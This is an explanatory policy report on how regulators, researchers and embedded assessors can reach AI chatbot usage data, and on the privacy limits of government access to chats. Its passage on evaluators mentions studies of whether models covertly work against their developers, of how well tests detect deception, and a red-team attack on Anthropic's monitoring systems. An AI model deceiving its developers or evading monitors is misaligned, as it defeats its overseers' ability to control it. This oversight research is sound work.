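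By 6 December there was no published finding or fine. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays Bloomberg's report that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January. The case may be difficult because the AI Act exempts some research, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers incidents during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks.

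The Commission has already learned more from its requests than from the incident reports, but it still depends on the companies' descriptions of their own work. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil-society groups and several researchers and politicians criticise the whole system on the same grounds. They argue that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU needs the capacity to verify those declarations.

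### Questions to chatbot companies in Australia and the US

Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, has put compulsory questions to companies much smaller than OpenAI. In October 2025 it sent legal notices to four providers of companion chatbots: Character Technologies, Glimpse.AI, Chai Research and Chub AI. The companies had to explain how they protected children from harms such as sexually explicit conversations and encouragement of self-harm. Those that failed to answer faced penalties of up to A$825,000 a day.

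These notices mainly produce information about policies and safeguards. The regulator can also ask for figures, and in earlier notices it asked social media companies about staffing and response times, among other things. It did not ask the four companies for a collection of users' conversations. An advantage of the Australian approach is that the regulator publishes summaries of the answers, so parents and researchers can compare companies. The public learns little from the EU's requests unless the Commission takes further action.

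The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies to answer questions about companion chatbots in September 2025. They were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC used section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which lets it study an industry without first suspecting a particular company of breaking the law. It asked how the companies test for harm to children, make money from engagement, enforce their age limits and use personal information from conversations.

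The orders cover policies and internal practices, and section 6(b) also allows the FTC to require statistics. The orders' published topics do not include a general demand for chat logs. These studies can produce unusually detailed information because companies are legally required to answer, but they can be slow. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and did not publish its staff report until September 2024, a period in which a chatbot company could replace its models several times.

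### The UK's two regulators

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 strengthened the UK privacy regulator's investigative powers by allowing it to demand specific documents, require a company to commission an expert report and compel current or former staff to attend interviews. The regulator could already inspect how an organisation handles personal data. Together, these powers can give it policies, statistics and, where relevant, conversations.

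However, its job is to establish whether a company handles personal data lawfully. It might examine chat logs to check whether a provider kept them for too long or used them without a proper legal basis. In February 2026 it opened investigations into X and xAI after people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Privacy law and misuse overlap in that case because each image involved personal data, but they overlap much less when someone uses a chatbot to write malware.

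Ofcom, which enforces the UK's Online Safety Act, could investigate how X dealt with illegal images on its social network, but said it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating such images. The Act covers chatbots that search the web or let users share content with each other, but leaves out some that only talk to one user at a time. In February 2026 the government announced that it would bring all AI chatbots under the Act's duties on illegal content.

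If the Act covers a chatbot, Ofcom can demand information, require an expert report, watch remotely as the company demonstrates its systems, and carry out inspections. These powers mostly produce policies, test results and statistics, but a few situations justify more detailed records. When a coroner investigates a child's death, Ofcom can obtain records of how the child used a service and require the company to preserve them. These could include conversations with a chatbot. This power is narrow because it concerns one person, a serious event and a defined purpose.

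### China's log rules

China requires companies to keep records before regulators ask for them. Its Cybersecurity Law makes network operators keep network logs for at least six months. Rules on labelling AI-generated content, in force since September 2025, set the same minimum for certain records when a provider gives a user content without a visible label. The authorities can then use those records to try to trace who received the content.

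China's 2023 rules on generative AI go further on misuse by requiring providers that discover illegal activity on their services to act against the user, keep the relevant records and report the activity to the authorities. Providers must also explain their training data and algorithms during official inspections and supply necessary technical support. Police rules from 2018 allow officers to enter internet companies' premises and copy relevant information.

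Officials can therefore obtain policies, statistics and records on individual users. The laws don't clearly require every provider to keep the full text of every conversation for six months, and the rules on generative AI forbid providers from unlawfully keeping information that identifies users. But records of illegal use would often include what the person typed.

The Chinese rules show that a government can impose log retention on a large AI industry. They are a poor model for democracies to copy directly, because the content they require providers to act against includes political speech. Keeping logs for six months could be reasonable in a country with independent courts and strict limits on access, but without those safeguards the logs could expose dissidents.

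### The US reporting rule that ended in 2025

The US federal government briefly required frontier developers to report information to it. President Biden created the requirement in October 2023 through Executive Order 14110, under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information about industries important to national defence. The order applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. It also covered companies with very large computing clusters.

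Developers had to tell the government about planned and current training, who held the model's weights and how they protected them, and the results of tests in which experts tried to make the model behave dangerously, such as by helping with a biological weapon. In January 2024 the White House said it had used the Act to compel developers to report this kind of information, especially safety test results, to the Department of Commerce.

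In September 2024 the department proposed a permanent rule that would have required quarterly reports. A separate proposal from January 2024 would have made US cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had finalised neither rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The revocation ended the order's reporting duty, and the quarterly reports never began.

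The loss to misuse monitoring was smaller than it might appear, because the scheme collected information about models, security and tests, but not chat logs or statistics on how people used a model after release. Officials could have learned from it that a model was capable of helping an attacker, but not how many people had tried to use it that way. The cloud proposal came closer to identifying misuse, but only by customers who trained their own models.

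The episode shows that such a power is fragile when it rests on an executive order, because a new president can remove it in a day. Repealing a statute requires a vote in Congress, but statutes offer only partial protection. The EU passed its logging duties into law and then postponed them before they took effect.

| Power | Policies and documents | Statistics | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU requests to model providers (Article 91) | Yes | Yes, if needed to assess compliance | Unclear |
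| EU inspections of some AI systems (Article 75a) | Yes | Yes | Probably, if relevant to compliance |
| Australia's 2025 notices | Yes | Some | No general demand |
| FTC's 2025 orders | Yes | Some | No general demand |
| UK privacy regulator | Yes | Yes | Yes, when checking how a company handles them |
| Ofcom, for chatbots within its remit | Yes | Yes | In limited cases, such as a child's death |
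| China's rules | Yes | Yes | Often, for illegal use |
| US reporting scheme, revoked in 2025 | Yes, about models and security | No usage statistics | No |

### Trade secrets

Companies have good reasons to worry about giving officials detailed records. A regulator could obtain the detection methods that companies keep out of public reports, as well as a frontier model's weights, which a competitor would pay a great deal for. A regulator that collects such material from several companies also becomes an attractive target for hackers.

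The EU's implementing regulation addresses part of this. Before appointing an outside expert, the Commission must consider the expert's contracts with providers over at least the previous 12 months and check the expert's security arrangements. If a company facing a fine wants to see unredacted documents in the case file, the Commission will normally show them only to named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts. They can't pass the documents to the company, and if they go to work for it within three years of the investigation, they must tell the Commission.

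These rules protect against careless disclosure but can't guarantee that nobody will break into the Commission's computers. The safest response is to copy less data. Officials could examine logs on the provider's own systems and take away only totals, a few redacted examples and notes on what they found.

### Too few staff

A regulator also needs staff who can understand the records and logs it receives. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, reports that the AI Office had more than 140 employees in 2026, including over 40 in its safety unit. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study in which the think tank Pour Demain judged the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

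Anthropic alone banned about 63,000 accounts a day in the first half of 2026. If 40 officials tried to review them all, each would have to get through more than 1,500 a day.

If officials reviewed 1,000 randomly chosen cases from a provider's bans for fraud, they could estimate the share that were mistaken to within about three percentage points, whether the provider had banned 100,000 accounts or 10 million. Sampling would not work for very rare misuse, such as serious attempts to make a biological weapon, where officials would need to look at every known case. A sample of bans also wouldn't show the misuse that classifiers missed. To find that, someone would have to check conversations that the classifiers had passed as harmless, most of which belong to ordinary users.

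The AI Office can also bring in outside experts and national authorities. When it finds that the provider of an AI system has broken the rules, Article 75a lets it recover the full cost of supervision and enforcement from the company. That helps after a successful case, but the office must still pay for the staff who find the problem. It can save effort by starting with informal discussions, which the European Commission describes as its first tool of choice, but a small office may come to rely on them because it can't manage anything tougher. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a civil-society group, who expected the first three to six months of enforcement to set the tone for years.

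### Companies and servers abroad

Most leading providers are American or Chinese, so other governments must often question companies outside their territory. The EU AI Act applies to any provider that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. But EU officials can enter only premises within the EU. If a provider has a sales office in Dublin and logs in Virginia, inspectors may find very little unless the company gives them remote access. US privacy law may also limit a US company's ability to give the content of communications to a foreign government.

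The EU's main leverage is access to its market. It can fine providers a share of their worldwide turnover and, in urgent cases, order a company to keep a model off the market during an investigation. For AI systems, *Article 75c* also provides for periodic payments, which add up the longer a company refuses. These powers give large companies a strong reason to comply. They are less effective against a small company with no assets or staff in the EU, and useless for conversations on an open-weight model that a person runs at home.

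Political pressure can weaken these powers even when the law is clear. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg notes that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could increase tensions. The Commission might reduce that risk by asking American, Chinese and European providers the same questions and publishing its criteria for choosing them.

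Australia has shown that a mid-sized country can make a foreign company answer its questions, though not quickly. In February 2023 its regulator asked Twitter how it dealt with child sexual abuse material. The company left some answers blank, and the regulator fined it A$610,500 that October. X Corp, which had absorbed Twitter in a merger, argued that it did not have to answer a notice addressed to a company that no longer existed. It lost in the Federal Court in 2024 and again on appeal in July 2025, almost two and a half years after the regulator sent its questions.

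## The case for access by independent researchers and assessors

Even if a regulator can force a company to hand over its users' conversations, it may have good reason not to want them. If officials suspected that a provider's detection software was missing most of the romance fraud on its chatbot, an independent team could check a sample of conversations on the provider's own computers and publish the share of frauds the software had missed. The officials would learn whether the provider's claims about detection were true without receiving any conversations.

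Researchers' independence matters most to people who have reason to fear the state. Someone who has asked a chatbot about their immigration status might accept a researcher reading the exchange under a duty of confidentiality, but object to an official reading it. Independent researchers can also report misuse by governments, which a government agency might prefer to keep quiet. One example is the surveillance system that a consultant built with Claude for Mali's intelligence service.

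Independent access still lets a stranger read private conversations. If researchers take copies away, a court may be able to order them to hand the copies over, so the case for access is much stronger when the data stay with the provider.

### Three ways to share usage data

*Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US digital rights group, proposes three ways for researchers to get data on AI use. Users can donate their conversations, and companies can publish transparency reports or give researchers direct access to logs. At the time, no major AI company had publicly shared chat logs with outside researchers.

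Data donation needs willing users and a practical way for them to share their chats. Nicholas favours a connection built by the company, through which a user could approve a particular study, see what it would collect and withdraw later. However, the company would decide which data to share, and could release users' prompts without the chatbot's replies.

Users can instead download their chat history and send it to a researcher. Privacy laws in the EU and California give people a right to take their data elsewhere, which makes this harder for companies to obstruct, though a full download may contain far more than the user meant to share. Researchers can also write a browser extension that records what a volunteer sees on screen. This needs no help from the company, but it may stop working whenever the company redesigns its website, is difficult to do on phones, and can expose the researchers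 to lawsuits.

Donation respects users' choices better than the other routes, but like the collections of shared links, it will reveal little about crime. It is more promising for studying harm from intense use. Someone who became delusional over months of talking to a chatbot and later recovered might be glad to let a psychiatrist read the conversations.

A transparency report raises fewer privacy problems, but it is useful only if the company answers questions that outsiders care about and explains its methods. For example, health officials might ask how often people use a chatbot to diagnose a particular disease. Even an accurate count can mislead, since a log often doesn't show why someone asked. As Nicholas points out, a request for an email chasing an unpaid bill could come from a scammer or from someone dreading an awkward conversation.

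With direct access, researchers don't have to rely on skewed samples of donated data or on reports the company controls, but this option carries the greatest risk to users. To reduce that risk, researchers could analyse logs inside a secure system that doesn't let them see or copy the raw text, or the company could run searches for them. Nicholas is unsure whether these methods would protect users well enough. Researchers would also need legal protection, because they could face serious liability if they ended up holding child sexual abuse material from the logs.

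Companies also object that a large collection of logs could help a competitor train a capable chatbot cheaply. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, trained one for about $300 using 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. But Nicholas notes that the US Food and Drug Administration gets drug companies to share clinical trial data with researchers without major risks to patients' privacy, so trade secrets and sensitive records don't rule out access altogether.

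### Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act

The EU already gives researchers a legal right to data from some large online services. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) applies to platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as "very large".

Researchers can ask the company directly for data that anyone can see, such as public posts. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and study risks to society that the Act covers. They don't have to work at a university, so non-profit groups can qualify.

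Data that the public can't see require a longer process, which opened in October 2025:

1. A researcher affiliated with a research organisation applies to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator for the Act. The coordinator in the country where the platform is based makes the decision. For many American companies, that country is Ireland. Researchers elsewhere in the EU can apply through their own coordinator, which gives an initial opinion.
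2. The coordinator checks the applicant's independence, funding and data security. It also checks that the project needs the data it asks for and would help people understand a systemic risk in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content, or judge a platform's efforts to reduce one. Applicants must promise to publish their results free of charge.
3. If the application passes, the coordinator sends the platform a formal request.
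4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can object only that it doesn't have the data, or that access would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must also suggest another way to meet the request.
5. The coordinator has another 15 days to decide.

The company doesn't choose the researchers and can't refuse a project because the findings might embarrass it, which is a considerable advantage over voluntary access. The company can still object on trade secret grounds, but the regulator decides whether the objection is justified.

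The access rules are of limited use for studying AI misuse because, as of early 2026, the Commission had not designated any standalone chatbot. OpenAI had reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025, well over twice the threshold for designation. The Commission was assessing whether to designate it. Grok is partly covered because X, a designated platform, has built it into its social network.

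Designation might not give researchers access to conversations either. Nicholas notes that a chat with an AI system could count as private communication, which would put it outside Article 40. Researchers might then get statistics on what ChatGPT searches for and which websites it shows, but little about what a fraudster typed.

### Canada's Bill C-34

On 10 June, the Canadian government introduced *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026), the proposed Safe Social Media Act, which explicitly mentions chatbots. Much of the debate about chatbots has followed the killings at Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account before the killings without telling the police.

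The bill covers AI systems that the public in Canada can reach through a website or app, that hold human-like conversations, and that people could use to simulate a lasting relationship such as friendship or therapy. A chatbot only has to be capable of this, so the definition probably includes ChatGPT and Claude as well as companion chatbots. The definition probably excludes a business's private connection to a model and an open-weight model that someone runs at home.

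A chatbot must also have a minimum number of users, which the government has not set, according to Mondaq. Cabinet could add a smaller service that posed a significant risk of harm to people in Canada.

Operators would have to reduce the risk that their chatbot communicates seven kinds of harmful content, including non-consensual sexual images, incitement to violence and terrorist material. If a user expressed an intention to kill or seriously hurt someone, the chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service with human staff. The seven kinds do not include fraud or malware, two of the most common forms of misuse, so the bill would reveal little about them.

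#### Safety plans

Each operator would have to send a digital safety plan to a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, and publish most of it. In the plan, the operator would assess the chatbot's risks, explain how well the safeguards worked, summarise its own research on harm and report how many times users had flagged harmful content or behaviour.

The most useful figure on misuse might be the number of times the operator has warned the police that a user could kill or seriously injure someone. OpenAI does not currently publish this figure. The public version would leave out trade secrets, the circumstances of each warning, and anything else that could prejudice an investigation.

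The public would learn less from the plans about chatbots than about social media. A social media company would have to report the volume of harmful content on its service, including what it removed. A chatbot operator would only have to count the reports it received from users, unless later regulations required more. People who use a chatbot to plan a crime won't report themselves, so this count would miss most misuse.

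#### What researchers could see

The bill's provisions on researchers apply to chatbots. The commission could accredit organisations whose main purpose is research or education, but not individuals. An accredited organisation could then see each safety plan's inventory of the electronic data that the operator used to prepare most of the plan. If a project needed some of that data, the commission could order the operator to provide it to named researchers. The operator could ask the commission to change or cancel the order if it could not comply or if complying would cause undue hardship.

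But the inventory for a chatbot excludes "content communicated during an interaction between the service and a user". Researchers can request only what the inventory lists, so they could not use these orders to get conversations. They might get records of users' complaints, classifier results or the length of sessions, if the operator had used them for its plan. From these, researchers could learn that an operator ignored thousands of complaints, but not whether its software had missed a fraud.

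The bill's record-keeping rules are also weaker for chatbots than for social media. A social media company that removes terrorist content or incitement to violence would have to preserve it for a year, while chatbot operators would have only a general duty to keep the records needed to check their compliance.

#### The commission's powers and the bill's progress

The commission could demand much more. It could summon witnesses, compel documents and issue orders that a court would enforce. Its inspectors could require any information they considered necessary to check compliance, and enter premises with a warrant or the occupier's consent. The bill doesn't exclude conversations from these powers, so officials might be able to read conversations that independent researchers could not. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) lists protection against unreasonable search among the constitutional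 rights the bill may affect.

The commission could fine a company up to C$10 million or 3% of its global revenue, whichever is greater. For offences such as defying a commission order, a court could impose a fine of up to C$20 million or 5%. The commission would also have to publish guidelines on when operators should warn the Royal Canadian Mounted Police about a dangerous user, but the bill does not make those warnings mandatory.

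Bill C-34 was not yet law in early December 2026. The House of Commons began debating it at second reading on 21 October, and it then went to the heritage committee. According to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), the committee had one day of public testimony left on 5 December and would turn to amendments in the new year. The government has a majority, so it can probably pass the bill in the form it wants.

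Even then, researchers would have to wait. Geist (2026), in *Regulator First, Rules Later*, criticises the bill for leaving roughly 50 key decisions to cabinet and to a commission that doesn't exist yet. These include the criteria for accrediting researchers and the conditions for protecting personal information, which will largely determine how useful the access is.

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

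While these laws developed, AI companies began to give outsiders access. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, was receiving access similar to an employee's. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, with Apollo Research and Transluce, which study how AI models behave, and with Goodfire, which examines their internal workings.

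| Assessor and company | What the assessor examines |
|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a company risk report |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| METR at OpenAI | Alignment (whether models behave as intended) and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
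| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training |

METR has a team of six at Anthropic. They use company computers and offices and can see roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. METR could examine how Anthropic investigates misuse, but without customer data it can't check the 11.4 million bans against the conversations that led to them.

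OpenAI's assessors also mainly study models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists the material they may receive, including unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. Some training data may come from users' chats, but none of the four projects aims to measure what customers do. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests.

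These arrangements are therefore much better suited to finding system failures than misuse. Some of the work is indirectly relevant to misuse. For example, Anthropic's partnership with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, will include testing safeguards. Faculty might find that Claude can be made to help with a cyberattack, but it wouldn't learn from this how many customers have done so.

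#### What the assessors may publish

METR has the strongest published terms. Anthropic can't veto its findings, but can require it to remove information in narrowly defined categories. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can object publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed. Other assessors at Anthropic start with less freedom, and those on the lowest of three access levels, including SecureBio, need the company's approval to publish.

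Apollo Research will publish two reports on its work at OpenAI. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI selects which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names.

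In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the programme falls short of that promise. That seems right for Apollo at least, since OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, a restriction that ordinary employees don't face.

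The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, which carries Reuters reporting, cites two people familiar with the talks who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. Anthropic's position apparently softened within days.

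### Who chooses the assessors, and who pays

Anthropic compares its assessors to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The company admits that the comparison is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. The main difference is that a bank can't choose its examiner or end the arrangement when a contract expires. Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their assessors, so an assessor that hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism.

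Payment creates a similar problem. Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate it. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it has a wider commercial interest in the industry. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

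Companies also pay the accountants who audit their finances, and those audits are still useful. But the law sets standards for financial audits, and in many countries a public body inspects the auditors' work. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded assessors should see or how they should report. Without such standards, a reader can't easily tell a thorough assessment from one in which the company kept the assessor away from the worst problems.

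Outsiders can find problems that a company has missed. A METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. Assessors could probably find gaps in misuse detection the same way if a company let them test its classifiers against a sample of real conversations. A government could make the results more credible by choosing the assessor, setting the size of the sample and funding the work through a levy on all large providers.

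### When platforms close research tools

Social media companies have often withdrawn access after researchers came to rely on it, or blocked research tools outside the companies' control. In 2021 Facebook shut down the NYU Ad Observer, a browser extension that volunteers used to send researchers the political advertisements they saw. Facebook argued the project broke its terms of service and a privacy agreement with the FTC. The volunteers had consented, and outside experts had audited the extension for privacy and security. The FTC said the agreement did not prohibit the project and criticised Facebook for using privacy "as a pretext to advance other aims".

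Facebook also stopped a project by the German group AlgorithmWatch, in which volunteers shared what Instagram recommended to them. In 2023 Twitter ended the free access that academics had used to study its posts. In 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers and journalists used to track how posts spread on Facebook and Instagram.

AI companies could do the same with less damage to their reputations, because chatbot conversations are private and few outsiders would notice what was missing. Nicholas therefore recommends that legislators protect researchers who collect donated chats in good faith, even without the company's permission. He also recommends protecting companies from privacy claims when they support careful research, which would make it harder for them to use privacy law as an excuse.

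A legal right to data lets researchers appeal to a regulator when a company doesn't cooperate. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for breaking the DSA, partly because X had obstructed researchers' access to public data. Under Bill C-34, an accredited organisation could complain to the commission if an operator ignored an access order, and each day of delay would count as a separate violation. The assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI can rely only on their contracts and publicity.

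## The case for limiting government access to conversations

Laws that give researchers and officials access to company data also expose the people who typed it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, compares chat logs to handwritten diaries. Its examples of sensitive prompts include questions about how to get abortion pills, stay safe at a protest or escape an abusive relationship. None of these is misuse, but any of them could harm the user if the wrong official read it. EFF also warns that people will stop asking such questions if they think someone is watching.

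AI companies may hold more than conversations. Abdalla reports that speakers at the Global Network Initiative's discussion in November 2026 also mentioned what companies infer about their users. An AI agent connected to someone's email or browser may have access to private messages, browsing history, screenshots and passwords. Other people wrote many of those messages and never agreed to share them with an AI company.

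Much of the recent argument is about a duty for companies to warn the police. After the Tumbler Ridge killings, Canadian ministers threatened to legislate because OpenAI had not reported the attacker's account. Geist (2026), a law professor at the University of Ottawa, opposed such a duty in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*. He argued that it would encourage companies to watch their users more closely, and that a low threshold could lead the police to investigate people who had done nothing wrong. The rule would presumably spread beyond chatbots, because technology companies also handle emails, text messages and stored documents.

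In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, Geist said that people would be reluctant to have Google monitor emails and report on them, and that he saw no significant difference with chatbots. One difference is that OpenAI's model writes half of the conversation, whereas Google carries messages between people. But that is a better reason to regulate the model's answers than to report the user. Mike Zajko, a sociologist, said in the same article that a vast number of chats could suggest some kind of risk, and that the police often lack the expertise to assess them, including when the user has mental health problems.

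Canada had already had a similar debate. Its earlier Online Harms bill, which lapsed in 2025, left out private communications and did not require companies to monitor them. According to Geist, the government added those limits after critics objected that a previous proposal encouraged surveillance and rapid reports to the police.

US law requires providers to report child sexual abuse material that they find but not to look for it, and appeals courts have upheld the reporting duty partly for that reason. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (De Mello Barreto, 2025) points out that a company may then choose not to look. If the government responds by ordering companies to look, it creates the duty to watch that Geist fears. It may also create a constitutional problem, because courts can treat a private company's search as the government's own if officials did enough to encourage it.

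Civil-liberties groups also expect governments to use safety data for other purposes. The US Department of Homeland Security has used WhatsApp data in an immigration-related investigation. In the second half of 2025 it sent Reddit 21 administrative subpoenas, which need no judge's approval. EFF reports that the department's immigration agency withdrew some of its subpoenas to technology companies after users or companies challenged them. These cases did not involve chatbots, but the department also obtained the first known federal warrant for ChatGPT data.

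### Subpoenas, warrants and emergencies

In the US, the Stored Communications Act sets out what the government needs to make a company hand over users' records. A subpoena may be enough for account details such as a name, an email address or payment information. For prompts and outputs, investigators normally get a search warrant, which a judge should grant only if there is probable cause to believe they contain evidence of a crime.

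No court has settled how the Act applies to chatbots. *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026) argues that the Act requires a warrant for both the user's prompts and the model's replies, since courts have treated exchanges between people and websites as electronic communications for more than 20 years. Federal investigators seem to accept this in practice. The FBI, for example, used a warrant to get a known suspect's prompts to Grok. OpenAI's policy requires a warrant or its equivalent for content, while xAI's refers to a "subpoena, court order, or warrant", which makes it less clear whether a warrant is required.

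The law allows but does not require a company to disclose data without a legal order if it reasonably believes that someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury. OpenAI disclosed data in response to one of the ten emergency requests it received in the second half of 2025.

Police can also get conversations without going to the company, by searching a user's phone. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, describes a vandalism case in which the suspect reportedly gave officers a passcode and consented to a search. The officers found that the suspect had asked ChatGPT about the consequences of smashing windshields. A company's promise to delete its logs does not protect a user whose phone still shows the conversation.

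Constitutional protection for chats is less certain than statutory protection. The Fourth Amendment limits government searches, but under the "third-party doctrine" people lose that protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to bank records in 1976. Taken literally, the doctrine would cover everything a person types into ChatGPT.

The court has since narrowed it. On 29 June 2026, it ruled 6–3 in *Chatrie v. United States* that police conduct a search when they get a phone's location history from Google, even if the user chose to turn that feature on. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do".

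That reasoning fits chatbots well, but *Chatrie* was about location data, and Best Lawyers warns that the case alone does not establish that the Fourth Amendment protects chat logs. If courts decided that the amendment doesn't protect them, users would have to rely on the Stored Communications Act, which Congress could weaken by an ordinary vote.

### Identifying a user from a prompt

The first known federal warrant for ChatGPT data came from a child abuse investigation. Homeland Security agents had been trying to identify the administrator of several abuse sites on the dark web, a part of the internet that hides who runs a site. The administrator told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT and shared some of the prompts and replies, which had nothing to do with the crime. One prompt asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q, a character from Star Trek.

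In September 2025, a court in Maine approved a warrant that described the user by these exchanges instead of by name. OpenAI had to find the account that had entered the Sherlock Holmes prompt on about 18 April and received particular replies, then supply identifying information, including names, login details and IP addresses. OpenAI apparently complied by sending a spreadsheet, and the government arrested a suspect. Abdalla credits the request with helping to solve the case, but the spreadsheet's contents are not public, so it is hard to tell how much they contributed.

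With an ordinary warrant, investigators start with a suspect and seek evidence about that person. With a "reverse" request, they start with a clue, such as a place or a phrase, and ask the company who matches it. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, considered the Maine warrant properly limited because it was very unlikely to match anyone else, and because investigators had good evidence linking that one user to the sites. A vaguer request, such as one for everyone who searched for a street address, might identify an arsonist, but also party guests and a pizza delivery driver. A request for everyone who asked a chatbot how a certain poison works would probably identify many crime novelists and worried parents.

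Google's experience suggests that reverse requests could become common. After Google began complying with geofence warrants, which cover everyone who was near a place at a given time, these warrants grew to more than a quarter of all those it received in the US. Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer comply with them.

The majority in *Chatrie* did not decide whether geofence warrants are valid. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, it left lower courts to decide whether the warrant in that case was specific enough and supported by probable cause. A federal appeals court had held in 2024 that such warrants are unconstitutional. As of May 2026, the Congressional Research Service knew of no binding federal decision on reverse requests for prompts.

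OpenAI's policy requires requests to unambiguously identify the account or accounts involved. Pfefferkorn asks how the company would apply this rule if a prompt matched many people. If it can search its logs for one user's words, it can probably also produce a list of thousands of users.

### How often governments ask

Government requests are still rare, but OpenAI's have risen quickly.

| Company and period | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests |
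|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 |

OpenAI received 794 requests in the first half of 2026, about eleven times as many as in the second half of 2024. That is still less than one request per million weekly users, since OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* says more than a billion people use its models each week.

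The companies do not always provide data. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests it received, covering 84 accounts, and 146 of the 224 non-content requests, covering 307 accounts. Anthropic provided data for both of its content requests and 7 of its 20 non-content requests. The totals don't show why the other requests produced no data. A company may have refused or had no matching records. The table also leaves out US national security demands, for which OpenAI reported a range of 0 to 249 for the same period.

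In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent the US child-abuse hotline about 160 unrequested reports for every government request it received. Those reports concern a serious crime that the law defines fairly clearly. A broad duty to report other kinds of misuse could give the police far more information about users than the growth in warrants has, without a judge approving each disclosure first.

Neither company publishes how many of the requests it received were reverse requests. EFF wants companies to count bulk orders separately, which would show whether the Maine warrant was an exception.

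### The chats OpenAI could not delete

OpenAI promises to erase deleted ChatGPT conversations from its systems, normally within 30 days. But in May 2025 a federal court in New York ordered the company to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, in case they contained evidence in the copyright case that The New York Times and other publishers had brought against it.

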